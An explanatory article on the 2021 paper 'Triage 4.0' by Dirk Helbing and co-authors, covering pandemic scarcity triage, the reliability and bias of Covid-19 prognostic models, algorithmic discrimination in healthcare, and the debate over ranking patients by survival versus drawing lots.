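# "Triage 4.0": Dirk Helbing and co-authors against algorithms that select who is treated

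## Triage in the Covid-19 pandemic and the origins of the paper

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when a health service cannot treat them all at once, or cannot treat some of them at all. Helbing, Beschorner and colleagues (2021), in *Triage 4.0*, warn that software and large stores of health data could turn this sorting into a selection of people by machine, in conflict with human rights and the constitution. Few people outside medicine knew the word before the pictures from the Italian city of Bergamo in spring 2020, according to OeAW's *Triage originally comes from military medicine* (2020), the Austrian Academy of Sciences' interview with its medical historian Daniela Angetter.

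The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice comes from armies. Medics in the Napoleonic wars treated the wounded by their prospects of survival, according to *COVID-19 and Triage*, an article in the security-policy journal *per Concordiam*. Later armies added military aims to the medical ones, putting soldiers before civilians and their own wounded before the enemy's. Ambulance crews today carry coloured tags for accidents with many victims. Green marks minor injuries, and yellow marks injuries that need urgent help but are not life-threatening. Red marks life-threatening injuries that need treatment at once. Black marks people the crew expects to die, who get only pain relief.

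Hospitals adopted the word for a milder practice. In an emergency department, triage sets the order in which staff see patients, as *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* explains. A patient with chest pain goes before one with a sprained ankle, but both eventually see a doctor. A mistake usually means a longer wait, though a serious one can be fatal.

Scarcity triage begins when there are fewer ventilators or intensive-care beds than patients who need them. Doctors must then compare how much each patient would gain from treatment, and the *Israeli Position Paper* on Covid-19 treats this comparison as central to the decision. The most serious case, which an emergency department would treat first, may come last because the patient's chances are so poor. *Triage* (2021), the programme of a public debate held by the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat),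 uses the word only for severe shortages of life-sustaining treatment. The dispute about *Triage 4.0* also concerns scarcity triage.

Lawyers further divide scarcity triage into ex-ante and ex-post triage. In ex-ante triage, for example, a doctor chooses which of two waiting patients gets the one free ventilator. In ex-post triage, the doctor takes the ventilator from a patient who is already on it and gives it to a newcomer with better prospects. The two can look alike medically but may differ in criminal law, because in ex-post triage the doctor actively ends a treatment that is keeping someone alive.

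### The shortages of spring 2020

Lombardy, the region around Milan, was the first part of the Western world that the pandemic hit hard. Italy had 5,179 intensive-care beds at the start, or 8.8 per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *The Italian document*. Patients with severe Covid-19 pneumonia could need help with breathing for weeks, so beds were slow to become free. At the peak, about 1,500 patients in Lombardy needed mechanical ventilation, and demand for intensive-care beds exceeded supply by at least 50%, according to *When Outcomes Diverge*, a study of patients from the region's hospitals. Patients who could manage with lighter breathing support mostly stayed on ordinary wards.

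*Take-Home Messages from the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a 26% death rate among 1,591 patients who entered intensive care in Lombardy between 20 February and 18 March. This figure excludes patients who did not get a bed. In *Saving Limited Resources During Covid-19 Pandemic*, Piazza (2020) wrote of an "inevitable selection of patients" and added that intensive-care doctors had also faced such choices before the pandemic, often alone.

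On 6 March 2020 the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care (SIAARTI) issued recommendations for deciding who receives intensive care when there are too few places. Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues, who wrote them, summarised them in English the following month in *Clinical ethics recommendations for the allocation of intensive care treatments* (2020). They consider rationing justifiable only after hospitals and authorities have tried to find more beds and to move patients elsewhere. If that fails, doctors should keep places for people with a much greater probability of survival and a longer life expectancy, "to maximize the benefits for the largest number of people". Age, other illnesses and general fitness count towards that judgement. They do not recommend treating patients in order of arrival, because this would shut out many curable patients who fall ill later. The criteria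 apply to everyone who needs intensive care, with or without the virus.

The original document went further on age. It said that hospitals might eventually have to set an age limit for admission, a sentence that *When Outcomes Diverge* quotes but the English summary omits. SIAARTI also covered both forms of scarcity triage. Doctors were to regard each admission as a trial, review it daily and withdraw treatment without delay if the patient was not responding. Patients without a place were to get palliative care, and staff were to discuss each decision among themselves and, where possible, with the patient or family.

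In Alsace the outbreak followed a religious meeting of about 2,000 people in Mulhouse in February. The city's main hospital had 36 intensive-care beds for an area of 480,000 inhabitants. *The outbreak of COVID-19 in Mulhouse* (Kuteifan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first patient with respiratory failure entered intensive care on 2 March, and that Covid-19 patients filled the whole medical unit by the start of the second week. Staff put beds into operating and recovery rooms. In the third week the army set up a 30-bed field hospital on the car park, and helicopters, trains and military aircraft carried patients to other parts of France and to Germany, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Of the 278 patients the hospital took into intensive care by 26 April, it moved 118 to units elsewhere, and 42 died. Strasbourg increased its intensive-care beds from 97 to 207, according to *Clinical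 characteristics and risk factors associated with severe COVID-19*.

That account is mostly about finding more beds. In *Management of a massive inflow of patients in a very large cluster*, Pointurier, Poidevin and colleagues (2022) later used the hospital's call register to describe how the Mulhouse doctors chose among patients. One intensive-care doctor on duty took all the calls for Covid-19 admissions. The doctor gave priority to patients who needed a breathing tube immediately and put the others on a waiting list, ordered by how ill they were and by their prognosis, which the doctor judged from their other illnesses, frailty and age. None of these accounts from Italy and Alsace describes a computer program making the choice.

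German hospitals had roughly 10,000 ventilators when experts forecast a need for about 40,000 intensive-care places, but the country built up enough capacity to avoid triage, according to Concordiam. Germany's intensive-care association, DIVI, had nevertheless issued triage guidance. Like SIAARTI's, it ranked patients by their chances of survival, but it left out life expectancy and forbade ranking by age alone.

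### Prognostic models and the SOFA score

Both societies asked doctors to estimate who would survive. One formal tool for this is a prognostic model, a formula or trained program that turns facts about a patient into an estimate of an outcome, such as the probability of death. A common kind, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the facts, $z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$, where the $x$ values might be age, blood pressure and oxygen level. It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A computer finds the weights that best fit the records of which past patients died and which lived. Machine-learning models can replace the sum with a much more complicated calculation, which may predict better but is harder to explain to the patient or the doctor. With either kind of model, a prediction of 30% means that about 30 in 100 similar patients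 would die if the model is well calibrated, but the prediction can't be used to identify which ones.

Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues published the older and cruder SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) in 1996. It grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys each from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure) and adds the grades to give a total between 0 and 24. Its creators meant it to describe how severe organ failure was, not to predict death. But higher scores tend to go with higher mortality and the score is quick to calculate, so some pandemic triage plans used it as a proxy for survival chances.

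Covid-19 brought more such tools. Donat, Mellati and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, tested an early French scheme that sorted patients by probability of survival, based on their medical history and the severity of their illness. It had four levels: high priority, intermediate priority, intensive care not needed, and intensive care not appropriate. The scheme was an algorithm in the sense of a fixed procedure, designed for use when resources were scarce. Other tools used machine learning. *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* compared a rule-based procedure suggested as a guideline in Germany with AI-based versions. The AI-based versions predicted significantly better what care patients would need, but staff could not inspect how they reached their predictions. Predicting that someone will need intensive care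 is different from deciding to refuse it, though the same data could be used for both.

### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

Helbing came to triage through a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram cannot stop it and can only steer it from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed further versions from 1976 on. Many people would steer towards the one person but would not let a surgeon kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to find out what makes the difference.

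Self-driving cars brought the trolley problem to a new audience. As *Controllable Planning, Responsibility, and Information in Automatic Driving Technology* (2019) stresses, a tram driver decides on the spot, whereas a car has to be programmed for such situations beforehand. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied people's preferences in these situations in the Moral Machine experiment, published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two outcomes they preferred. The scenes varied the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the victims were human or animal, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or not, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing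 humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

These answers come from a game in which players had to choose one set of victims and could not ask the car to treat everyone alike. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, engineers can learn from such cases. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* discusses Johannes Himmelreich's objection that a trolley case is about what one person should do, while the real task is to find a rule that a divided society can accept.

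### From the guest article to "Triage 4.0"

Dirk Helbing, born in 1965, trained as a physicist and is known for models of pedestrian crowds and traffic jams. He studied in Göttingen, wrote his doctoral thesis in Stuttgart on modelling social processes, and became a professor in Dresden in 2000, according to his report on a fellowship year in Berlin (Helbing, in *The Struggle for Our Future*). He has taught at ETH Zurich since 2007 and now works there on computational social science, the study of society with data and simulations. His eight co-authors on *Triage 4.0* work in business ethics (Thomas Beschorner and Peter Seele), economics (Bruno Frey), sociology (Andreas Diekmann), the ethics of AI (Thilo Hagendorff), information systems (Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff), the philosophy of technology (Jeroen van den Hoven) and governance (Andrej Zwitter), and none is a physician. Frey, van den Hoven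 and Zwitter had earlier signed a manifesto with him against "citizen scores", numbers that rate people on centrally collected personal data (Helbing, Frey and colleagues, in *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter*).

The first of the 2020 texts, *Ethisch sterben lassen* ("letting people die ethically") by Helbing and Seele (2020), appeared on 23 March in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Zurich daily, seventeen days after the SIAARTI recommendations. They had written it before the pandemic, and it does not contain the word "triage". Their worry was ecological. Novelists had imagined artificial intelligences that save the Earth by killing off part of humanity, and Helbing and Seele wrote, without naming any think tank, that "depopulation" had been discussed in think tanks and workshops for some time.

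Helbing and Seele saw the makings of such a system in customer lifetime value, a firm's estimate of what a customer will still be worth to it, which they considered closely related to the Chinese social credit score. They argued that if this kind of scoring reached medicine through electronic patient records, a program could calculate for which patients an operation was still economically worthwhile. They blamed the trolley problem for making the question "whose life is worth more?" respectable, and attributed the problem to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total result. That is unfair to Foot, who was not a utilitarian and used the case to ask why saving the greater number is not always right. Helbing and Seele's more original point was that a law specifying whom self-driving cars should kill could legitimise machines that kill in any later resource crisis.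 They proposed giving people equal chances in unavoidable conflicts instead, and ended by citing the Swiss constitution, under which the core of fundamental rights is inviolable.

USI's *Ethical challenges in the age of digitisation* (2020), a summary from Seele's university in Lugano, still presented the article in April as one about digitisation. Helbing introduced the word triage in a talk on 12 May at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, titled "Sustainability, Digital Revolution, and Triage: Back to the Future". In the abstract he called the unsustainable state of the world a matter of life and death, to a degree nobody had thought possible before the pandemic. He now saw the shortage of ventilators as a first instance of a general shortage.

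In July, Helbing (2020) extended the word "triage" still further on his blog FuturICT, applying it to an imagined economy that hands out goods by credit score. If there are a hundred thousand cars, the people with the highest scores get theirs first, those in the middle are sometimes lucky, and those at the bottom live on what is left. "This is, what we call triage", he wrote. Few doctors would call it that. SIAARTI ranked patients by what treatment could do for them, not by how they had behaved, as a credit score does. Another July text on the blog claimed that some doctors had drugged hopeless cases with opiates and sedatives "and put them to death", but gave no source for this grave charge. Relieving a dying patient's breathlessness is not killing, and SIAARTI required palliative care for these patients.

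Velev (2020) interviewed Helbing for the Bulgarian News Agency on 20 November, and the interview appeared on the blog as *Digital Democracies will be able to combine the best of all systems*. Helbing said that detailed personal profiles could be used for triage decisions, and that triage meant "a war-like regime" in which even the right to live is in doubt. He had described how this could happen in a blog essay of 3 August. In his scenario, parliament passes a law on whom self-driving cars should spare, so as to save valuable lives. Later, resources run short, and the same algorithms sort out the people who are "too much", perhaps by the million. This is a conjecture about how institutions might gradually go wrong, and the essay also contains much wilder ones, including that a secret "digital God" probably exists already.

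"Death by Algorithm?" appeared on 26 November through Project Syndicate. In it, Helbing and Seele reworked their March article and moved the pandemic to the front. They asked who should die first if there is not enough for everyone, and stated, in the version reprinted by Malaysiakini, that AI was already helping to triage Covid-19 patients. In the longer version on the blog, they named no hospital or program that did so and did not say which kind of triage they meant. Their practical advice put new emphasis on preventing shortages instead of accepting the trolley problem as given. Just as drivers can slow down and fit better brakes, a society can build up reserves, diverse solutions and local organisation.

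Nearly a year later, on 17 November 2021, Helbing and his eight co-authors published the full argument in the *Journal of European CME*, a journal for doctors' continuing education. In the subtitle of *Triage 4.0*, they asked whether "Today's Data-Driven Medical System" was still compatible with the constitution.

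## What the paper argues and how it was received

Helbing and his co-authors do not oppose the use of health data as such. They expect machine learning to bring more accurate diagnoses, better treatments and better value for money, but they worry about unwanted side effects, which "may in fact be terrible". This claim is more modest than the one in Helbing's blog essay of August 2020, which describes programs sorting out unwanted people by the million. The "4.0" in the title echoes "Industrie 4.0", the German slogan for factories run on networked data.

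The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors promise in the Physician's Pledge that age, disability or social standing will not come between them and a patient. This is a moral premise.
2. People have never allowed machines to make life-and-death decisions without supervision, but someone may already have broken this taboo. The first half is a claim about history, the second a conjecture.
3. Predictions about patients are often unreliable. Here the authors cite evidence, a review of Covid-19 models.
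4. Programs that work with health data can discriminate. This is a factual claim, and other researchers have since tested it.
5. Death may become "mechanised", so that a technical process settles who is left to die. This is a conjecture about where prediction could lead.
6. Medicine may then select people by their genes, their social position or their behaviour, or let the technology do the selecting. This is also a conjecture.
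7. Such selection may have eugenic effects or amount to social Darwinism, the idea that the weak should lose out. The authors are drawing an analogy with history.
8. Many side effects show only after years, and medicine still lacks the criteria, experience and methods to rule out disaster. This is an argument for caution.
9. Handing decisions, responsibility or control to machines could therefore be dangerous and irresponsible, and would conflict with human rights and "our constitution".

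"Triage 4.0" uses firmer wording at the end. Selection "may" have eugenic effects and handing it over to algorithms "could" be dangerous, but the handover "would" conflict with human rights. The human rights claim doesn't really depend on the others. If it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who lives, it is wrong even when the machine predicts perfectly and treats all groups alike. The claims about unreliable predictions and discrimination instead support the conclusion that today's programs are not good enough, a problem that better programs could eventually fix.

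Neither the subtitle nor the abstract names the country whose constitution is meant. The nine authors worked in Switzerland, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, so they did not share a single constitution. Helbing and Seele had cited the Swiss constitution in March 2020. The country matters because triage law differs between countries and changes over time. In Germany, for example, the Constitutional Court struck down the federal triage rule in September 2025, ruling that such rules are generally for the states to make, according to *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*.

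The abstract names no hospital and no triage program already in use. It calls for prohibiting algorithms from selecting who is treated, and says people should keep the decisions, the responsibility and the control. This would still allow programs that advise a doctor, but it is unclear how much influence they could have. A doctor who approves whatever the program recommends is still formally responsible but no longer makes the decision.

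### The pledge and the taboo

The Physician's Pledge, a World Medical Association text also known as the Declaration of Geneva, lists disease, along with age and disability, among the things that must not "intervene between my duty and my patient". Taken literally, this would forbid every triage plan that ranks patients by prognosis, including the one SIAARTI wrote for doctors working without computers. A more natural reading is that the pledge forbids prejudice but gives no guidance when two patients need the same bed. On either reading, a doctor who puts a man last simply because he is old breaks the pledge just as a program would, so the authors need another reason to object to the program.

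The taboo on unsupervised machines could supply that reason. The best evidence that someone has already broken it comes from war. According to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, weapons that could act without human control used to be either defensive, like the American Aegis missile-defence system, or aimed at equipment, like Israel's Harop, which destroys radar. Autonomous drones have since reportedly attacked people without human oversight. "Never" is still too strong, since landmines have killed unsupervised for more than a century, though a mine does not choose between victims. Medicine offers no such clear case. In Mulhouse, where the pressure on beds was extreme, a doctor made the choice by telephone.

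### How reliable were the Covid-19 models?

Helbing and his co-authors support their claim about unreliable predictions with a review of 107 prognostic models for Covid-19, and report that all but one had a high risk of bias. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues first published the review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, in April 2020 and updated it four times. The number 107 comes from the third update, which covered work found up to 1 July 2020.

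The exception had at best an unclear risk of bias, because no version of the review up to that point had found a model with a low risk. The reviewers did pick out one prognostic model as promising, the 4C Mortality Score, and asked for further tests of it on other groups of patients.

"Bias" also has a technical meaning here. Wynants and colleagues used a checklist that covers the choice of patients, the facts used for prediction, the definition of the outcome and the statistical analysis. A high risk of bias means that a model will probably perform worse in practice than its makers reported, not that it treats women, disabled people or ethnic minorities unfairly. Readers could easily confuse the two meanings because "Triage 4.0" goes on to discuss discrimination.

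The final update appeared after *Triage 4.0* and covered 606 prognostic models, of which 29 had a low risk of bias, 32 an unclear risk and 545 a high risk. Of the 606, 381 were new models and 225 were tests of existing models on other patients. Only seven of the new models had a low risk of bias. The share at high risk had fallen from about 99% to 90%, but the paper's point still held for the great majority of models.

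The most common fault was too little data, which affected 67% of the 606 models. A typical new model was based on 414 patients, of whom 74 had died or had another outcome the model was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in those patients and then predict poorly for others. Researchers also rarely checked calibration. Of the 593 models for people who already had Covid-19, only 152 came with a graph comparing predicted with actual risks.

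Even in well-conducted studies, such models are far from accurate enough to settle a choice between two patients. The C index, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who will die than to one who will survive, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When researchers tested existing models on new patients in studies with a low risk of bias, the C index ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. At 0.78, a model would rank two such patients the wrong way round about 22 times in 100, and at 0.56 about 44 times.

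Wynants and colleagues named five models that performed adequately and advised against routine use of most of the others before independent testing. Still, 42% of the new models were available as a chart, web calculator, points score or other ready-made tool. The review does not show how many hospitals used them, or how many used them to decide who got a ventilator. A second review, *Prognostic models in COVID-19 infection that predict severity*, covered much the same literature and was even more critical, finding a high risk of bias in 312 of 314 studies.

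None of this shows that doctors would do better without the models. In a shortage they have to predict somehow, and the older tools are weak too. *Algorithmic prognostication in critical care* (2021) points out that scores for severity of illness have existed for decades, yet nobody has shown that they predict well for individual patients or improve their outcomes. In *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0*, the German comparison of emergency-department tools, a version that combined human rules with AI outperformed the written guideline, as the AI-based versions did. The evidence on reliability is a good reason not to trust an untested model, but a weaker reason to prefer unaided judgement, which also has reliability problems and which researchers test less often.

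### Discrimination without anyone intending it

Every triage rule treats people differently, so the question is when different treatment becomes discrimination. Schneider (2021), in *Diskriminierungsgefahren und Regulationsansätze bei der medizinischen Nutzung von KI*, distinguishes legitimate differentiation from unjustified discrimination and stresses that programs classify people as members of groups. Schneider also writes about predictive *Todesalgorithmen* ("death algorithms"), so Helbing and his co-authors were not the only ones to use the phrase.

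The best-known example comes from everyday American healthcare. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science*. They studied a commercial program that helped choose patients for a limited number of places in extra care, such as additional nursing time. The program gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone in the top 3%.

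The program did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. That is true on average, but the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

The program predicted costs accurately, since Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have about the same costs. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

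This fault is quite different from the ones that Wynants and colleagues found, because more data and better statistics would only have made the program better at predicting the wrong thing. Fixing it required changing what the program predicted. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a version on the number of active chronic illnesses instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. The manufacturer then worked with them on a score that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

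The case supports the fear of harmful side effects. But it counts against the suggestion that such effects stay hidden until it is too late, because outsiders found the fault and showed how to reduce it. They could do so only because they had both the scores and the patients' medical records, which makers and hospitals rarely share. The program was also not used to decide who would live, and patients who missed out on the extra places still had their ordinary care.

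A later study by Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues, *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), came closer to scarcity triage. It tested the SOFA score on 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. A simulated crisis plan based on SOFA wrongly excluded 9.4% of all Black patients from the highest priority group. A nurse can add up a SOFA score on paper, so the problem does not depend on artificial intelligence.

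*The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a 2024 review of 63 studies by Shazia Siddique and colleagues, found that some algorithms had narrowed the gap between groups, such as the revised rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Others, including severity scores used to allocate intensive care, had kept or widened it. Discrimination is therefore a real danger of the tools that triage plans relied on, but using an algorithm doesn't necessarily lead to it.

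### The "mechanisation of death"

Hospitals already use programs that estimate how likely a patient is to die within a given period. In *Forecasting Mortality*, Mokhtari-Dizaji describes their increasing use in American hospitals, where the estimates are based on health records, laboratory results and bodily measurements. Hospitals often present these programs as planning aids. CDA-AMC, Canada's agency for assessing drugs and health technology, describes a program used in cancer care that alerts the doctor if a patient has a high risk of dying soon, to prompt a conversation with the patient about the end of life. That conversation can give patients more say, provided they remain free to choose further treatment.

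The same prediction can be used for other purposes. Fierce Healthcare recounts allegations that HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, encouraged staff to move more patients into palliative and end-of-life care, which would free beds sooner and improve the hospitals' quality scores. Some sources in an NBC News investigation described a program at certain HCA hospitals that calculates the risk of death. The article also includes the response that AI never replaces the human decision. If the allegations are true, though, human decision-making did not protect patients, because staff would have made every decision themselves under pressure from their employer, with a program identifying the patients.

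A prediction of death can also lead doctors to act in a way that causes it. Suppose that 100 patients have the same poor score and that 40 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors trust the score and withdraw treatment from all of them, all 100 may die. The records then show a death rate of 100% instead of 60%, and a program trained on those records will rate similar patients as hopeless. Doctors still formally make the decisions, but nobody can see the program's mistakes in the records. This is probably the most plausible way for "mechanisation" to happen, and requiring a human to take the final decision would not prevent it. To prevent it, hospitals would have to keep treating some patients with poor scores and record how they fared.

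### From selection to eugenics

The four kinds of selection listed in the abstract differ in how close they are to current practice. A mild form of selection by social position has already happened in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where poor access to care lowered a patient's score. Selection by behaviour would require something like the credit scores discussed on Helbing's blog, which neither SIAARTI nor DIVI used. Genetic selection would mean giving or refusing treatment because of inherited traits. Helbing and his co-authors use "technological selection" to mean that technology sorts people into those it helps to live and those it does not.

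In German, *Selektion* also recalls the sorting of prisoners at Auschwitz into those who would work and those whom the SS would kill at once. That history gives the word its force, but it is also where the analogy is weakest, because the Nazis set out to kill, while a triage plan is meant to save as many patients as possible. In *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post*, repeatedly reassigning intensive-care places by chances of survival lowered deaths in every group of patients studied, including disabled people.

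Eugenics, strictly speaking, means trying to change which inherited traits pass to the next generation. Triage could have such an effect only if it selected among many people who might still have children, and did so by traits they could pass on. Most of the patients who lost out under the plans of 2020 would have been old, and a pandemic of a few years could hardly change a population's genes. The paper's claim makes more sense if "eugenic" refers to an attitude, the habit of ranking people by their biological worth. A health system could fall into that habit without affecting heredity, and the paper's opening pledge would be a good argument against it.

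### Reception

The paper drew little response, and no public debate about it is apparent. PubMed, the main database of medical research, lists it, as do university catalogues in Vienna and St Gallen, where two of the co-authors worked. The St Gallen record marks it as refereed. Searches for the title return entries like these, but no published reply, newspaper report or later work in which Helbing or a co-author takes up the argument again. Such searches would miss works that cite the paper only in a footnote, so it may well have some citations.

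USI, Seele's university, had at least published a notice about the guest article of March 2020. By November 2021 the first shock of the pandemic was long past, and lawyers and computer scientists were unlikely to come across the paper in a medical journal.

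## Choosing patients by predicted survival or by lot

Even without algorithms, someone has to choose between two patients who need the same ventilator, whether by prognosis, by order of arrival or by lot. Most pandemic guidelines relied on prognosis and advised against first come, first served, according to *Ethics of ICU triage during COVID-19* (Vinay, Baumann and Biller-Andorno, 2021). Helbing and Seele wanted to give everyone the same chance instead.

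### The case for ranking by survival

The main argument for ranking patients is that more of them live. A ventilator used for three weeks by a patient who then dies might have saved someone else in that time. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (White and Lo, 2020) sets out a points system for American hospitals on this basis. Everyone who normally qualifies for intensive care stays eligible and gets a score from 1 to 8, with low scores for those likely to benefit most. The score combines the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive, based on how severe the illness is, with their chance of surviving longer, based on their other illnesses. Health workers and others with vital tasks in the pandemic get a lower score because they can save other people. If two patients tie, the younger one goes first because they have had less of a life so far.

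White and Lo rejected plans that bar whole groups from intensive care, such as people with severe heart failure or severe cognitive impairment. Such plans apply a test to only some patients, and the people they exclude may conclude that their lives are "not worth saving". A ban is also too rigid when a hospital has no free ventilators one day and several a few days later. Under the points system, a patient with a poor score is no better off than under a ban while the shortage lasts, but can have a ventilator as soon as there are enough.

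Another argument for a rule is that someone other than the treating doctor can apply it. White and Lo gave the decision to a triage officer or team, to make it more objective and to spare the doctor a conflict of loyalties. Families can read a published rule and object if the hospital breaks it, and researchers can test it on old records. They can't check an exhausted doctor's hunch in these ways, and the doctor may favour one patient without realising it.

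People can defend ranking without being utilitarians, although Helbing and Seele tended to assume otherwise. Vinay and colleagues point out that egalitarians can also support saving as many lives as possible, as a way of respecting each person equally. Contractualists, who ask which rules everyone could agree to in advance, can support it too.

### A worked example

Suppose two patients will both die without a ventilator, and only one ventilator is available. With it, one patient has an 80% chance of survival and the other a 30% chance. Over 100 such pairs, always treating the patient with the better prospects saves 80 people. A coin toss picks each kind of patient about 50 times and saves $50 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.3 = 55$ people, 25 fewer.

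The contractualist argument, using the same numbers, is that people would choose ranking if they did not know which of the two patients they would be, because their chance of survival would be 40% under ranking and 27.5% under the coin toss. But real people know something about their health. Someone with a serious chronic illness can expect to be the patient with the 30% chance, so they have less reason to agree to ranking.

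The gain also depends on how good the score is. If it ranks a pair correctly with probability $q$, it saves 80 people per 100 pairs when it is right and 30 when it is wrong:

$$80q + 30(1-q) = 30 + 50q$$

Choosing by a perfect score saves 80 people, and choosing by a score with $q = 0.8$ saves 70. At $q = 0.5$ the score saves 55, the same as a coin toss, and below that it saves fewer. Hospitals can't calculate $q$ from their records, because the records show whether a patient lived, not what chance the patient had. The benefit of a score also depends on how far apart the patients' chances are. If they were 55% and 50%, a perfect score would save only 2.5 more people per 100 pairs than a coin toss.

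### The equal-chances rule

In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented three laws requiring robots not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. He later placed a law against harming humanity above the other three. In *An Extension of Asimov's Robotics Laws*, Nagler, van den Hoven and Helbing (2017) asked how autonomous systems should decide in life-and-death dilemmas, and what such dilemmas require of humans.

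Helbing and Seele listed Asimov's laws in their article of March 2020 and added two rules. Under rule 5, people and robots must do everything they can to prevent ethical dilemmas. Rule 6 applies only if a conflict remains despite these efforts, and it gives everyone an equal chance for the sake of fairness. The lottery is thus a last resort, and comparing it with ranking only on a night when a hospital can't treat everyone leaves out the duty to prevent such dilemmas.

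An argument about incentives links the two rules. If chance decides, a shortage can hit anyone, so everyone has a reason to prevent it. When people are ranked by score, those near the top do not feel the shortage and need not care how the others fare. Helbing and Seele also found some relief in leaving the outcome to chance, which they compared to what insurers call an act of God.

The incentive argument works better against scores based on money or social standing than against scores based on prognosis, because rich people can expect to have good credit but may still have a poor prognosis. Ranking by predicted survival also tends to count against older people, including many who run governments and hospitals, so the powerful would have a reason to prevent shortages under that system too.

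In the worked example, the prospect of a lottery would have to prevent nearly half of the conflicts that would occur under ranking for the lottery to save as many people as ranking does. A hospital with a ventilator for both patients saves 110 people per 100 pairs. If fear of the lottery leads society to prevent a share $f$ of the conflicts, the lottery saves $110f + 55(1-f) = 55 + 55f$ people, which reaches the 80 saved by ranking only when $f$ is about 0.45. Helbing and Seele gave no evidence that the prospect of a lottery would prevent any conflicts, and a government can build up reserves without adopting one.

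### Arguments for and against lotteries

Nine days after *Triage 4.0* appeared, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli published *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (2021), a systematic case against lotteries. He examined six arguments for them, including convenience, tie-breaking and equal chances.

Lotteries are quick, take little effort, and seem to relieve doctors of the burden of deciding who lives. Fumagalli replies that doctors usually have time for at least a rough comparison, and that lives matter more than the effort it takes. Doctors who use a lottery are also still responsible for that choice.

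Lotteries are more attractive as tie-breakers. Fumagalli objects that two patients' claims are almost never exactly equal. But defenders need only argue that doctors often cannot tell which claim is stronger, in which case drawing lots is more honest than relying on a one-point difference in an unreliable score. Fumagalli accepts that such cases occur but thinks doctors can often see large differences in need or expected benefit, so the two sides are fairly close on this point. A hospital could rank patients in broad bands and draw lots within each band, though White and Lo would favor the younger patient instead.

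The deeper disagreement is about patients whose prospects clearly differ. Fumagalli argues that people's lives can be equally worthy while their claims to a particular treatment differ in strength. This is a good answer to the charge that ranking by survival must treat some lives as worth less, but it doesn't explain why a poor prognosis should weaken a claim. The patient with the 30% chance will die without the ventilator, just like the other, and has as much to lose. Ranking leaves this patient with no chance of treatment, rather than a smaller one.

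The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that when a good cannot be divided, a chance of getting it is the next best thing. He also held that other considerations, such as the amount of good at stake, can outweigh fairness. His account of fairness would lead to a weighted lottery. If the patients' chances of getting the ventilator were in the ratio 8 to 3, like their chances of survival, about 66 people would live per 100 pairs, compared with 80 under ranking and 55 with a fair coin. Fumagalli points out that a weighted lottery needs the same information about patients as ranking, and possibly more, so it loses the advantage of simplicity.

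A lottery can also keep bad reasons, such as prejudice or a misleading score, out of a decision. Its defenders recommend it when the danger from bad reasons is greater than the benefit from good ones. In triage, this depends on how well the scores work.

### Two simulations of scarcity triage

In *Simulation der Letalität*, Garber, Brunner and colleagues (2023) compared drawing lots with ranking patients in a simulated intensive-care unit of 60 beds, the capacity of the university hospital in Augsburg. At the start 70 patients needed a bed, and ten more were waiting at each of three later points. Seventy percent of the patients had a disability or an earlier illness. The researchers drew each patient's risk of death from distributions based on published studies, assumed that everyone without a bed would die, and ran the simulation 10,000 times. The table shows the death rate among patients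 in the beds at the first of the later points.

| How the hospital filled its beds | All patients | No disability or earlier illness | Disability or earlier illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot throughout | 35.4% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| 90% by lot and 10% by survival, later changes by lot | 34.1% | 15.7% | 42.9% |
| 90% by lot and 10% by survival, later changes by survival | 27.9% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| By survival throughout | 25.3% | 16.0% | 31.5% |

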